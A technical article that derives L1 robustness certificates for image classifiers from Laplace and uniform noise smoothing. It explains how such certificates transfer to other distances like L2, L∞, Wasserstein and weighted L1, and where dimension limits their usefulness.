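# Extending L1 robustness certificates from Laplace noise to other image metrics

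## Robustness certificates and the L1 guarantee from Laplace noise

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can adjust the pixels can usually switch the label with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated distance can switch the label.

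One of the simplest robustness certificates comes from adding Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, to every pixel. The classifier is run many times on noisy copies of the image, and the most common label is chosen. That label provably stays the same under any change to the image up to a certain L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. Often, though, a different kind of change matters, such as a slight brightening of the whole picture or a rotation of the camera. The Laplace argument can be extended to such changes in several ways, all of which depend on exactly what it proves.

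### Threat models and distances

The threat model is the set of changed images an attacker may submit. It usually contains every image within a given distance of the original, so the choice of distance determines which changes are allowed. The L0 distance counts how many values changed, regardless of how much. L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest single change. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read the sign as "yield". The sticker is small in L0 because it alters few pixels, even if it alters them drastically. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel slightly, so it is small in L∞ but can be very large in L1.

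If each colour value is scaled to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, an L1 radius of 1 allows one value to change from zero to its maximum, or 255 values to change by one step each. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by one step gives an L1 distance of about 12. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for the 1,000-class benchmark ImageNet, the same invisible change gives a distance of about 590. Published L1 experiments mostly report radii between 0.5 and 4, which cover concentrated changes or faint changes to part of an image, but are too small to cover even a one-step brightening of the whole image.

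Many defences against adversarial examples train and test the network on known attacks but offer no proof of robustness. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, we can conclude only that a specific attack failed against such a network. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. A certificate proves that no attack within the threat model, known or unknown, can change the network's label for an input. The certified radius is the distance from the input within which the proof holds. Because the label itself may be wrong, the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

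### Voting under noise

Some methods compute a certificate by analysing the network's internals, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues found no exact method of this kind that scaled beyond about 100,000 activations. Randomized smoothing doesn't require this analysis and works with any network, which is called the base classifier. It adds random noise to every value of the image, records the label the network returns, and repeats this with new noise. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. The probabilities of the most likely and second most likely labels under the noise are written pA and pB.

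Adding Laplace noise helps because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Noisy copies of the original and altered images come from nearly the same distribution, so the vote shares for the two images cannot differ much. The proof uses this overlap and assumes nothing about the network.

How useful the proof is still depends on the network. Networks trained only on clean images tend to give erratic answers on noisy ones, which keeps pA too low for a worthwhile radius, so in practice people train the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Laplace smoothing of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network reached 12.3% certified accuracy at L1 radius 1, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Training with noise raised this to 38.8%.

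### The Laplace argument step by step

A Laplace variable with scale b has density (1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b). Adding independent noise of this kind to each of the d values in an image gives a noise vector z with joint density (1/2b)^d·e^(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The guarantee is in L1 because the exponent contains the L1 norm.

Suppose the attacker replaces the image x by x + δ, where δ has L1 size r. The noise needed to produce a given noisy picture y is y − x from the original image and y − x − δ from the altered one. By the triangle inequality, the L1 sizes of these two noise vectors differ by at most r, so the two densities at y differ by a factor of at most e^(r/b). Because this bound holds at every y, it also holds when we add up over all the noisy pictures that the base classifier labels "cat". The probability of "cat" can therefore shrink or grow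 by a factor of at most e^(r/b), and the same is true of every other label.

In the worst case the attacker pushes the winner down to e^(−r/b)·pA and some rival up to e^(r/b)·pB. The winner keeps its place as long as the former exceeds the latter, which rearranges to

r < (b/2)·ln(pA/pB).

It makes no difference which rival gains, since pB is an upper limit on all of them.

The argument comes from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics from a database without exposing any one person's record. A randomised computation is ε-differentially private if swapping the database for a neighbouring one changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Adding Laplace noise is a standard way to achieve this. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and the pixels as its records, and named their defence PixelDP. For Laplace noise, their robustness condition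 is pA > e^(2ε)·pB. When the noise is added directly to the pixels, ε equals r/b and the condition becomes the formula above. They averaged the network's scores where later work counts votes, but the algebra is the same. They also used the post-processing property, which says that anything computed from a private output is also private. For robustness, this means that the part of the network after the noise can be anything.

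Papers give the width of Laplace noise as either its scale b or its standard deviation σ = √2·b. Lecuyer and colleagues include the √2 when they define the noise but omit it from the condition for the largest attack a prediction can withstand. Putting a standard deviation into that condition gives a radius about 41% too large, so the certificate is invalid.

### A tighter radius from the same votes

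The ratio formula is loose when one label has most of the vote. If pA = 0.99 and the change has L1 size b, the ratio argument allows the winner's probability to fall by a factor of e, to about 0.36. But the other labels together hold only 0.01, and their total can grow by at most a factor of e, to about 0.027, so the winner must keep at least about 0.973.

In general, the probability of everything except the winner starts at 1 − pA and can reach at most e^(r/b)·(1 − pA). The winner keeps at least 1 − e^(r/b)·(1 − pA), while a rival has at most e^(r/b)·pB. The label holds whenever the winner's floor exceeds the rival's ceiling, that is, whenever

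r < −b·ln(1 − pA + pB).

Each inequality proves a valid radius, so the L1 certificate of Teng and colleagues (2019) is the larger of the two. With b = 1, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the ratio formula gives ½·ln 99 ≈ 2.30 and the complement formula gives −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91, a 70% longer radius from the same noise and the same votes. The ratio formula gives the larger radius when many labels share the remaining probability. At pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1, it gives 0.69 and the complement formula gives 0.36.

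Nearly everyone sets pB to its largest possible value, 1 − pA. The complement formula then never gives less than the ratio formula, and it simplifies to −b·ln(2(1 − pA)). *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives this expression differently, by optimising over all possible base classifiers, and confirms that it equals the earlier L1 result. *TSS* (2020), a framework for certifying image transformations, derives −b·ln(1 − pA + pB) for Laplace noise on a single parameter when pA is above one half and pB is below it.

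*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) shows that the simplified radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from pA alone. For example, a base classifier might look at one pixel and return label A unless its noisy value exceeds the original by more than a threshold t. The noise exceeds t with probability ½·e^(−t/b), so the classifier has the required pA when t = −b·ln(2(1 − pA)). An attacker who raises that pixel by t splits the vote evenly, and raising it any further changes the prediction. Real networks are not built this way and may well resist larger changes, but proving that they do requires more information than pA.

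### Estimating the vote by sampling

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network. One can only draw noise many times and count. Cohen and colleagues gave the procedure that most later work follows, for Gaussian noise and L2 distance, and it carries over to Laplace noise with only the noise and the final formula replaced:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent label as the guess for the winner.
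2. Draw a much larger fresh batch, 100,000 copies, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, at a chosen failure rate α, typically 0.001.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise set pB to one minus the bound and compute the radius.

The second batch has to be fresh, because reusing the votes that picked the winner would bias the estimate upwards. A bound of 0.99 requires roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to go to the guessed label.

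The Laplace inequality is exact, so the only uncertainty comes from estimating pA. With probability at most α, the true pA lies below the bound, and the stated radius may be too large. At α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 test images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. More samples do not remove this risk, which α fixes in advance, but they allow larger radii. Even if every vote goes to the same label, the bound on pA is only α^(1/n) for n samples. At α = 0.001, this caps the Laplace radius at about 8.9·b with 100,000 samples and about 6.6·b with 10,000.

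Another limitation is that the certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, which has infinitely many votes, while a deployed system takes a finite number and abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can force frequent abstentions by bringing the vote close to even while staying inside the certified radius.

This sampling is slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card of the time, and they certified 500 pictures rather than the full test set. The protocol has changed little since. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses 100 copies for the guess, a failure rate of 0.001 and 500 ImageNet images, though with 10,000 copies for the estimate. It also introduces a tighter confidence interval for methods that estimate pB separately. The standard correction splits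 the failure rate over all the classes, whereas the new interval typically has to allow for only three to five.

### Uniform noise, and where L1 certificates stand

Laplace noise is not the only noise that gives an L1 radius. Draw each value's noise evenly from the interval between −λ and λ instead. The noisy copies of an image then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and the noisy copies of the altered image fill the same cube, slightly displaced. The part of one cube that lies outside the other is at most r/(2λ) of its volume, where r is again the L1 size of the change. So every label's probability moves by at most r/(2λ), this time as a difference and not as a factor. The winner loses at most that much, a rival gains at most that much, and the label holds for

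r < λ·(pA − pB).

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, credit the bound to Lee and colleagues (2019), who published it without experiments. Yang and colleagues supplied the experiments, along with a theoretical argument that noise with cube-shaped level sets is the best additive noise for L1. Their comparison, in per cent certified accuracy:

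| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 18 |

Uniform noise gives higher certified accuracy than Laplace noise in every comparison, with a lead of 20 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 1. The radius formulas alone would not have predicted such a consistent lead. When both noises have the same standard deviation, with b = 1 and λ ≈ 2.45, the uniform radius is larger at pA = 0.8 (1.47 against 0.92), but the Laplace radius is larger at pA = 0.99 (3.91 against 2.40). The two radii are equal near pA = 0.94, so Laplace noise certifies a larger radius only on images where the vote is almost unanimous. Either too few images are like that, or networks classify more accurately under uniform noise, and we can't tell which from certified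 accuracy alone.

These figures are from 2020, and later methods certify larger L1 radii. Levine and Feizi did so with a scheme that needs no random sampling. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses the fact that an adversarial image must itself be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The Laplace and uniform formulas ignore this constraint, so they also guard against inputs that aren't valid images. Adding the constraint to the formulas gave significantly larger L1 radii with the same classifier and noise.

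The Laplace bound is still in use. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) applies it to conformal prediction, where a model returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the notation used here, the paper gives the growth factor as 2^(r/b), but the integral behind it gives e^(r/b). The factor needs correcting before reuse, because the smaller base understates how far an attacker can move the probabilities. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues still used Laplace and uniform smoothing as their L1 baselines, with 39.7% and 48.2% on ImageNet at radius 1, within a point of the 2020 figures. They report higher numbers for their own method, which replaces most of the sampling with an approximation derived for Gaussian noise.

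## The rule for moving a certificate to another threat model

The Laplace argument requires only a list of numbers, independent noise of a known scale on each, and a limit on how far the attacker can move the list in L1. The numbers can be pixel values, but they can also be the outputs of a network's first layer. We call any list of numbers that represents an image a code. To turn a certificate for codes into a certificate for images, we have to know how far in L1 each permitted change to the image can move the code.

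### The rule and its proof

Take an image x with code c. The system adds noise to the code, runs the base classifier on the result and takes a vote. The source certificate guarantees the same winning label at every code within L1 distance R of c. Three conditions let us carry this guarantee over to a target metric:

1. Every permitted image at target distance r from x has a code within L1 distance K·r of c, where K is a fixed number.
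2. The label depends only on the image that a code represents, so two codes for the same image always give the same label.
3. The noise follows the same distribution at every code, and the same processing comes after it.

The label of x then holds for every permitted image at a target distance below R/K.

To prove this, pick any such image x′, at target distance r < R/K. By condition 1, x′ has a code c′ with ‖c′ − c‖₁ ≤ K·r < R. By condition 3, the votes at c and c′ differ only in where the noise is centred. The source certificate covers this difference, so both codes get the same label. If the system uses a different code for x′, that code also gets the same label by condition 2.

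Condition 2 matters because a deployed system receives only x′, not the original image, so it cannot search for the code of x′ nearest to c.

Condition 3 rules out noise that adapts to the image. If the noise scale is slightly larger at c′ than at c, the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails, so e^(r/b) no longer bounds it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives a certificate for Laplace noise with a different scale on each pixel. The proof compares x and x + δ under the same set of scales, but the algorithm uses a noise generator to compute the scales from the image. The proof therefore covers an altered image only if the system keeps the scales it used for the original.

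The proof uses only R from the source certificate, so the rule applies equally to uniform noise. The failure rate α of the sampling step also stays the same. Condition 1 concerns only distances from x, so K needs to hold only around x. Requiring a single K for all images is stricter, but it avoids working out a new K for each image.

### Which way the inequality must run

Under Condition 1, the source distance, which is the L1 distance between codes, is at most K times the target distance. Every image the attacker may submit therefore has a code inside the region that the L1 certificate covers. The reverse inequality would only give a lower bound on the distance between codes, so it would not show that the certificate covers them.

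An L1 radius of 1 does not guarantee an L∞ radius of 1. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 changes it by only 0.01 in L∞ but about 31 in L1, so the L1 certificate does not cover it. The mistake is easy to make because L∞ is at most L1, since the largest single change to an image never exceeds the sum of all the changes.

Some guarantees carry over between threat models in only one direction. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) compares privacy guarantees for adding or removing a database record with guarantees for replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee for additions and removals carries over to replacements with K = 2. A guarantee for replacements doesn't carry over to additions and removals, because no number of replacements can change the size of the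 database. For example, a program that publishes the exact number of records is perfectly private under replacement, since its output never changes, but removing a single record changes the published number.

Whether an inequality holds can also depend on which inputs are permitted. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues stress this for databases, where allowing only databases of one size changes which comparisons are possible. For images, an inequality that holds between pictures of equal total brightness may fail for a pair with different totals, so the statement of K should specify which images are permitted.

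### Three ways to supply the codes

The simplest code for an image is the image itself. Conditions 2 and 3 then hold for ordinary smoothing, and we only need to prove an inequality between the two distances. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) does this for the Wasserstein distance W1, which measures the pixel mass moved times the distance it travels. Moving mass m lowers one pixel by m and raises another by m, which adds at most 2m to the L1 distance. The mass times distance for that move is at least m, because different pixels are at least one unit apart. So L1 is at most 2·W1, and an L1 radius R gives a W1 radius of R/2. The factor 2 cannot be improved, because moving half a unit of mass from one pixel to a neighbour gives an L1 distance of 1 and a W1 distance of 0.5.

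Alternatively, an encoder can compute the code. It gives each image exactly one code, so condition 2 again holds, and K is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, with the target distance measured on its input and L1 on its output. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define robustness and Lipschitz constants for arbitrary distances in the same way in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity. When one map follows another, their constants multiply, provided the distance on the output of the first is the distance on the input of the second. The product is a valid bound for the whole chain, but Brau and colleagues note that it is typically far too large for an ordinary trained network. Overestimating K makes the radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate is invalid only if K is underestimated.

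A decoder maps in the opposite direction, from codes to images, and many codes may produce the same image. Suppose a code has one number for each pixel value, plus a brightness number that the decoder adds to all of them. Raising the brightness by t and lowering every other number by t leaves the image unchanged, so each image has infinitely many codes. With Laplace noise on the whole code, the base classifier receives the image plus independent noise on each value and one random shift shared by all the values. The distribution of this input depends only on the image, so condition 2 holds.

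The gain can be large. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 changes it by about 12 in ordinary L1 distance, but in this scheme the brightened image has a code only 1/255 away. The target distance here is the smallest total of shared shift and individual changes that produces the altered image, and K is 1 by construction. However, the network has to classify images whose brightness varies randomly, which may lower pA and therefore R.

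The same reasoning works for any linear decoder, because decoding a noisy code gives the original image plus the decoded noise, whichever code we started from. The system can therefore add the decoded noise directly to the image without computing a code. Levine and Feizi's main certificate has this form, with codes that list how much mass moves between adjacent pixels. Moving mass around a closed loop doesn't change the image, so these codes are not unique either. The proof picks any code for the original image, shows that the altered image has a code at L1 distance exactly W1 from it, and applies the L1 certificate.

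### The rule as metric differential privacy

Privacy researchers had the transfer rule for encoders years before randomized smoothing. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, replaced the neighbouring databases of ordinary differential privacy with a distance d of the user's choice. For a randomised computation M, they require

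P[M(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(d(x, x′)) · P[M(x′) ∈ Z]

for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set of outputs Z. This is now called metric differential privacy. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (2025), a survey, lists the distances people have used, among them geographic distance for locations and Word Mover's Distance for text. The latter is the least cost of turning one document's word distribution into another's, so it is a close relative of the Wasserstein distance between images.

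Adding Laplace noise of scale b to a code satisfies the definition with d equal to the L1 distance divided by b. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues state that if a function multiplies distances by at most K, then applying it before a d-private computation gives a guarantee with K times the original distance. A change of target size r can therefore alter any label's probability by a factor of at most e^(K·r/b). The two Laplace radii become

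r < (b/2K)·ln(pA/pB) and r < −(b/K)·ln(1 − pA + pB).

*Bunched Fuzz* (2022), a paper on tracking sensitivity in programs, treats the noise as one more map in the chain. It measures the distance between two output distributions by the logarithm of the largest ratio between their probabilities. With Laplace noise of scale b, this distance is at most 1/b times the distance between the inputs to the noise step. Multiplying the bounds for the encoder (K), the noise (1/b), and everything after it (at most 1) gives a bound of K/b for the whole system.

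The factor of at most 1 is the post-processing property. *DP-MIND* (2026), which applies differential privacy to questions about long documents, states that the property also holds for metric differential privacy. The property requires that the later computation not use any of the confidential data, as *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains. In a classifier, the clean image corresponds to the confidential data, so a skip connection that carried clean pixels past the noise would break condition 3 and void the certificate.

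Condition 2 also has a counterpart. If d assigns distance zero to two different inputs, the permitted factor is e⁰ = 1, so the two must have identical output distributions, as *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) points out. Two codes for one image are such a pair. This requirement is slightly stronger than condition 2, which requires only identical labels, but in practice one establishes condition 2 by showing that the distributions are identical.

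Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, go further and argue that privacy and robustness are equivalent. They call a randomised classifier robust if permitted changes to the input barely change its output distribution, as measured by a divergence already used in privacy research. The equivalence follows immediately from these definitions, as they note. But a certificate has to guarantee that the winning label stays the same, which also requires pA and pB.

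In another respect, metric differential privacy requires more than a certificate does, because the ratio bound must hold for every set of outputs. Uniform noise violates this bound because some noisy images can come from one input image but not the other, which makes the ratio infinite. Uniform noise still has a valid L1 radius, and that radius transfers by the rule above.

### A weighted L1 target with two pixels

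Some parts of an input are harder to tamper with than others. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford et al., 2021) gives the example of malware, where changing certain features would stop the program from working. A weighted distance can express this. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a change to the second counts four times as much as the same change to the first. The target distance is then |δ₁| + 4|δ₂|, so an attacker limited to distance r can change pixel 1 alone by up to r, or pixel 2 alone by up to r/4.

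Plain conversion uses the image as its own code. The ordinary L1 distance |δ₁| + |δ₂| never exceeds the target distance, so K = 1 and an L1 radius of R gives a target radius of R.

The alternative is to rescale the noise. If the encoder multiplies pixel 2 by four, the L1 distance between codes equals the target distance and K is again 1. Laplace noise of scale b on this code is equivalent to noise of scale b on pixel 1 and b/4 on pixel 2, because the base classifier can divide pixel 2 by four after the noise is added. A composition theorem from Guerra-Balboa and colleagues gives the same result without an encoder. When separate parts of the input receive independent noise, their privacy distances add, which here gives |δ₁|/b + 4|δ₂|/b.

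Both methods compute the radius from pA with the same formula, so any difference in radius comes from pA. The values in the table are for b = 1 and infinitely many votes. Each base classifier changes its label when the quantity it depends on rises by more than 2.

| Base classifier looks at | Radius, plain conversion | Radius, rescaled noise | Cheapest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
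| Pixel 2 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Sum of both pixels | 1.31 | 1.94 | 2 |

When the classifier looks only at pixel 2, the attacker has to raise that pixel by 2, which is a distance of 8 in the target metric. Rescaled noise certifies the full distance, while plain conversion certifies a quarter of it. When the classifier looks at the sum, the smallest successful attack changes pixel 1 and has a distance of 2. Plain conversion still certifies much less than that, because the noise on pixel 2 is wider than the target metric requires and takes votes away from the predicted class.

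This slack comes from certifying codes that no attacker can reach. The L1 certificate also covers a change of R to pixel 2, which has size 4R in the attacker's metric. By area, three quarters of the certified region lies beyond the attacker's budget. The waste grows with dimension, and with ten pixels of weight 4, the attacker can reach less than a millionth of the certified volume. The L1 radius is already tight for a classifier that looks only at pixel 1, so better algebra would not recover the loss. Doing better requires changing the noise or learning more about the classifier.

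Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give an extreme example of unreachable codes. Their target distance is 1 between any two different numbers. Laplace noise on the numbers themselves gives no guarantee for this distance, since two numbers can differ by any amount. If a function first maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, the codes are never more than 1 apart and the guarantee holds. The noise still fails to protect codes outside that range, but no input produces them.

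Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the noise must satisfy the full guarantee on the codes if every pair of codes is joined by a shortest chain of steps, each of which stretches the target distance by the full factor K. Multiplying pixel 2 by four meets this condition because it makes the two distances equal everywhere. Plain conversion does not meet it, because a step along pixel 2 stretches the distance by only a quarter of K.

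Rescaling also works for other noise and norms. *ANCER* (2021) certifies weighted L1 distances with rescaled uniform noise. In the two-pixel example, noise between −1 and 1 on pixel 1 and between −1/4 and 1/4 on pixel 2 gives a weighted radius of pA − pB, which is the uniform formula with λ = 1. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) generalizes this. If equal noise certifies a radius R, the rescaled noise certifies any change whose norm is at most R after each coordinate is divided by its own noise scale. The paper also converts this bound to an unweighted radius of R times the smallest scale, which is only R/4 for the two-pixel noise with b = 1. Noise shaped for one target can therefore give a small radius for another.

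Erdemir and colleagues tested shaped noise on a Twitter spam detector with 31 input features, using Gaussian noise and weighted L2 distances. On a network trained with standard adversarial training, equal noise on every feature certified 51% of samples, while noise weighted by each feature's importance certified 61% to 64%. They matched the sets of attacks only by average size, so some of the gain may come from certifying against a different set of attacks.

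## Converting an L1 radius with a norm inequality

The simplest transfer keeps the same classifier, noise and votes, and changes only the last step of the calculation, where we divide the L1 radius by a constant K. The image is its own code, so K is just the largest possible ratio of the L1 distance to the target distance. For L2 and L∞, this ratio grows with the size of the image, and the converted radius may be too small to be useful.

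### What an L1 radius gives

Write δ for the change to the image, d for the number of values, each between 0 and 1, and R for the L1 radius. The label then holds under any one of these limits:

| Target | Limit on the change | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | below R/√d | Cauchy–Schwarz gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d·‖δ‖₂ |
| L∞ | below R/d | None of the d changes exceeds the largest, so ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d·‖δ‖∞ |
| L0 | fewer than R values | No value can change by more than 1, so ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ‖δ‖₀ |
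| W1 | below R/2 | Moving mass m changes two values by m and costs at least m, so ‖δ‖₁ ≤ 2·W1 |

The inequality in each row cannot be improved, because some change to the image makes it an equality. For L2 and L∞, that change alters every value by the same amount. The L1 radius also carries over unchanged to Lp with p below 1 if we measure the change by the sum of |δᵢ|^p.

An L1 radius of 4 is at the top of the published range. It converts as follows:

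| Target | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| L∞ | 0.0013 | 0.000027 |
| Values changed outright | 3 | 3 |
| W1 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255. The L∞ radius is a third of a step on CIFAR-10 and under a hundredth of a step on ImageNet, so the L∞ guarantee covers no such image except the original. The L2 ball contains other images, but it is much smaller than the L1 ball it came from. On CIFAR-10 it allows one-step changes in up to 338 values, compared with 1,019 for the L1 ball. On ImageNet it allows one-step changes in only six values.

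The L0 entry is 3, the number of values in one colour pixel, because the certificate covers only L1 distances below 4. The count can be higher for a particular image, since K needs to hold only around that image. If every value in the image is 0.5, none can move by more than 0.5, so the same radius covers seven changed values.

The W1 entry is in raw units of pixel value times distance, and it applies only to attacks that move brightness between pixels without adding or removing any. W1 is normally measured between images whose pixel values sum to 1, so we divide the radius by the sum of the image's pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with an average pixel value of one half, the sum is 1,536 and the radius becomes 0.0013.

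### Starting from Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives an L2 radius of S = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), when pB takes its largest possible value. Here Φ⁻¹(pA) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability pA, for example 2.33 when pA is 0.99. This radius also converts:

| Target | Limit on the change | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below S | The length of a vector never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries |
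| L∞ | below S/√d | ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞ |
| L0 | fewer than S² values | k changes of at most 1 have length at most √k |
| W1 | below S/√2 | Moving mass m makes a change of length √2·m, and lengths obey the triangle inequality |

Gaussian noise can give a larger certified radius than Laplace noise even for distances close to L1. At equal standard deviation and equal pA, its L1 radius is larger until pA reaches about 0.95. Its W1 radius is larger until pA reaches about 0.999, because the conversion divides the Gaussian radius by only √2 and the Laplace radius by 2.

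Certifying an L∞ radius by conversion takes far more Laplace noise than Gaussian noise. Experiments often use an L∞ limit of 8/255, which on CIFAR-10 requires a certified L1 radius of 96.4 or L2 radius of 1.74. When the top class gets 99% of the votes, certifying the L2 radius takes Gaussian noise with σ = 0.75, while certifying the L1 radius takes Laplace noise with b = 24.6, nearly 25 times the full range of a pixel value.

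Most of this gap comes from the conversion rather than from Laplace noise itself. Suppose the attacker raises every value by a small amount t. Each value then contributes a factor of about e^(t/b) or e^(−t/b) to the ratio of the two densities at a given noisy image, depending on the sign of its noise. The L1 bound covers the case where all d signs agree, which gives a ratio of e^(d·t/b). But the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the exponent is typically only about √d·t/b.

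Yang and colleagues turned this observation into a certificate. They computed how fast any label's probability can grow as the attacker changes the image, which for Laplace noise and L∞ depends on a sum of d coin tosses. Integrating the growth rate gives an L∞ radius of approximately b·Φ⁻¹(pA)/√d. Image certificates should use their exact binomial formula, since the approximation is not a proved bound. With b = 1 and pA = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, the same votes give a direct radius about 33 times the converted one.

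### Noise designed for L∞

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give equally natural guarantees for general Lp distances. The obvious candidate for L∞ is a density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/λ), which replaces the L1 norm in the Laplace density with the L∞ norm. Its L∞ radius is −λ·ln(2(1 − pA)), which does not contain d.

The dimension d still matters because it affects the width of the noise. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near its surface, so a draw from this density usually has a largest entry near d·λ, and each value has a standard deviation of about d·λ/√3. On CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 1 requires a λ of about 0.00056. The next table uses the formulas of Yang and colleagues to compare L∞ radii, in units of 1/255, with the standard deviation fixed at 1 and pA at 0.99.

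| Noise | Route to the L∞ radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | L2 radius divided by √d | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Laplace | direct | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Exponential in L∞ | direct | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| Laplace | L1 radius divided by d | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| Uniform | direct | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Uniform | L1 radius divided by d | 0.14 | 0.003 |

Uniform noise did best for L1 but does worst here, and analyzing it directly hardly improves the result. If every value shifts by t, the shifted noise cube still overlaps a fraction (1 − t/2λ)^d of the original, which falls to one half when t is only about 1.4·λ/d.

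The comparison assumes that the network is equally accurate under every noise. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that the shape of the noise made almost no difference to pA on CIFAR-10 at a fixed standard deviation. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of the shape depends on the network. A fully connected network did equally well under all three noises, but a Wide ResNet, which is convolutional, was more accurate under uniform noise. They attribute most of uniform noise's lead in L1 to this higher accuracy. Such a gain cannot make up for an L∞ radius about fifty times smaller.

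Yang and colleagues also worked out the ideal noise shape for each distance, meaning the one that gives the largest radius when pA is barely above one half. For L∞, this shape is a polytope (a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three) that is hard to sample from in high dimensions. A sphere approximates it to within a constant factor, and Gaussian noise has spherical level sets. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, spherical noise certified L∞ robustness better than noise shaped like a cube or the L1 ball.

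### The dimension limit

Kumar and colleagues explain why the shape of the noise distribution matters so little. A base classifier might add up all the values of the image and return label A when the total is below a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value gives the total a standard deviation of √d·σ. An attacker who raises every value by t raises the total by d·t, so a t of order σ/√d is enough to change the label. For large d, the noise in the total is close to normal whatever the distribution of the noise on each value.

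This gives an upper limit on any L∞ radius that rests on pA and pB alone. For symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value, and two classes, the limit is

σ/√(2d·(1 − pA)).

At pA = 0.99 this is about three times the Gaussian radius. For general p above 2, the factor 1/√d becomes d^(1/p−1/2).

Yang and colleagues prove a limit of the same order for every kind of noise, including noise whose distribution changes with the image. Their theorem concerns smoothing schemes that meet two requirements:

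1. If a label has probability at least 1/2 + s at an image, it keeps probability at least 1/2 at every image within distance ε.
2. For any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has label probabilities that differ by at least ℓ between them.

The second requirement rules out noise so wide that all images look alike. If s is small enough compared with ℓ, ε can be at most of order d^(1/p−1/2) for p above 2, and at most a constant for p between 1 and 2. For L∞ the order is 1/√d, which Gaussian smoothing already achieves. The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* gives the exponent with its sign reversed, so its bound would place no limit on L∞.

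The second requirement is quite demanding for L∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single value, black in one and fully bright in the other, are at L∞ distance 1. The noise must leave that difference detectable, even though image classification doesn't require detecting it.

Suppose we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block, so that d grows 49-fold. A classifier that first averages each block reduces the noise by a factor of seven, so we can make the noise seven times wider without losing any votes. The L2 radius and √d both grow sevenfold, so their ratio, the L∞ radius, doesn't change. This is consistent with the theorem, whose second requirement fails because the wider noise hides individual pixel values.

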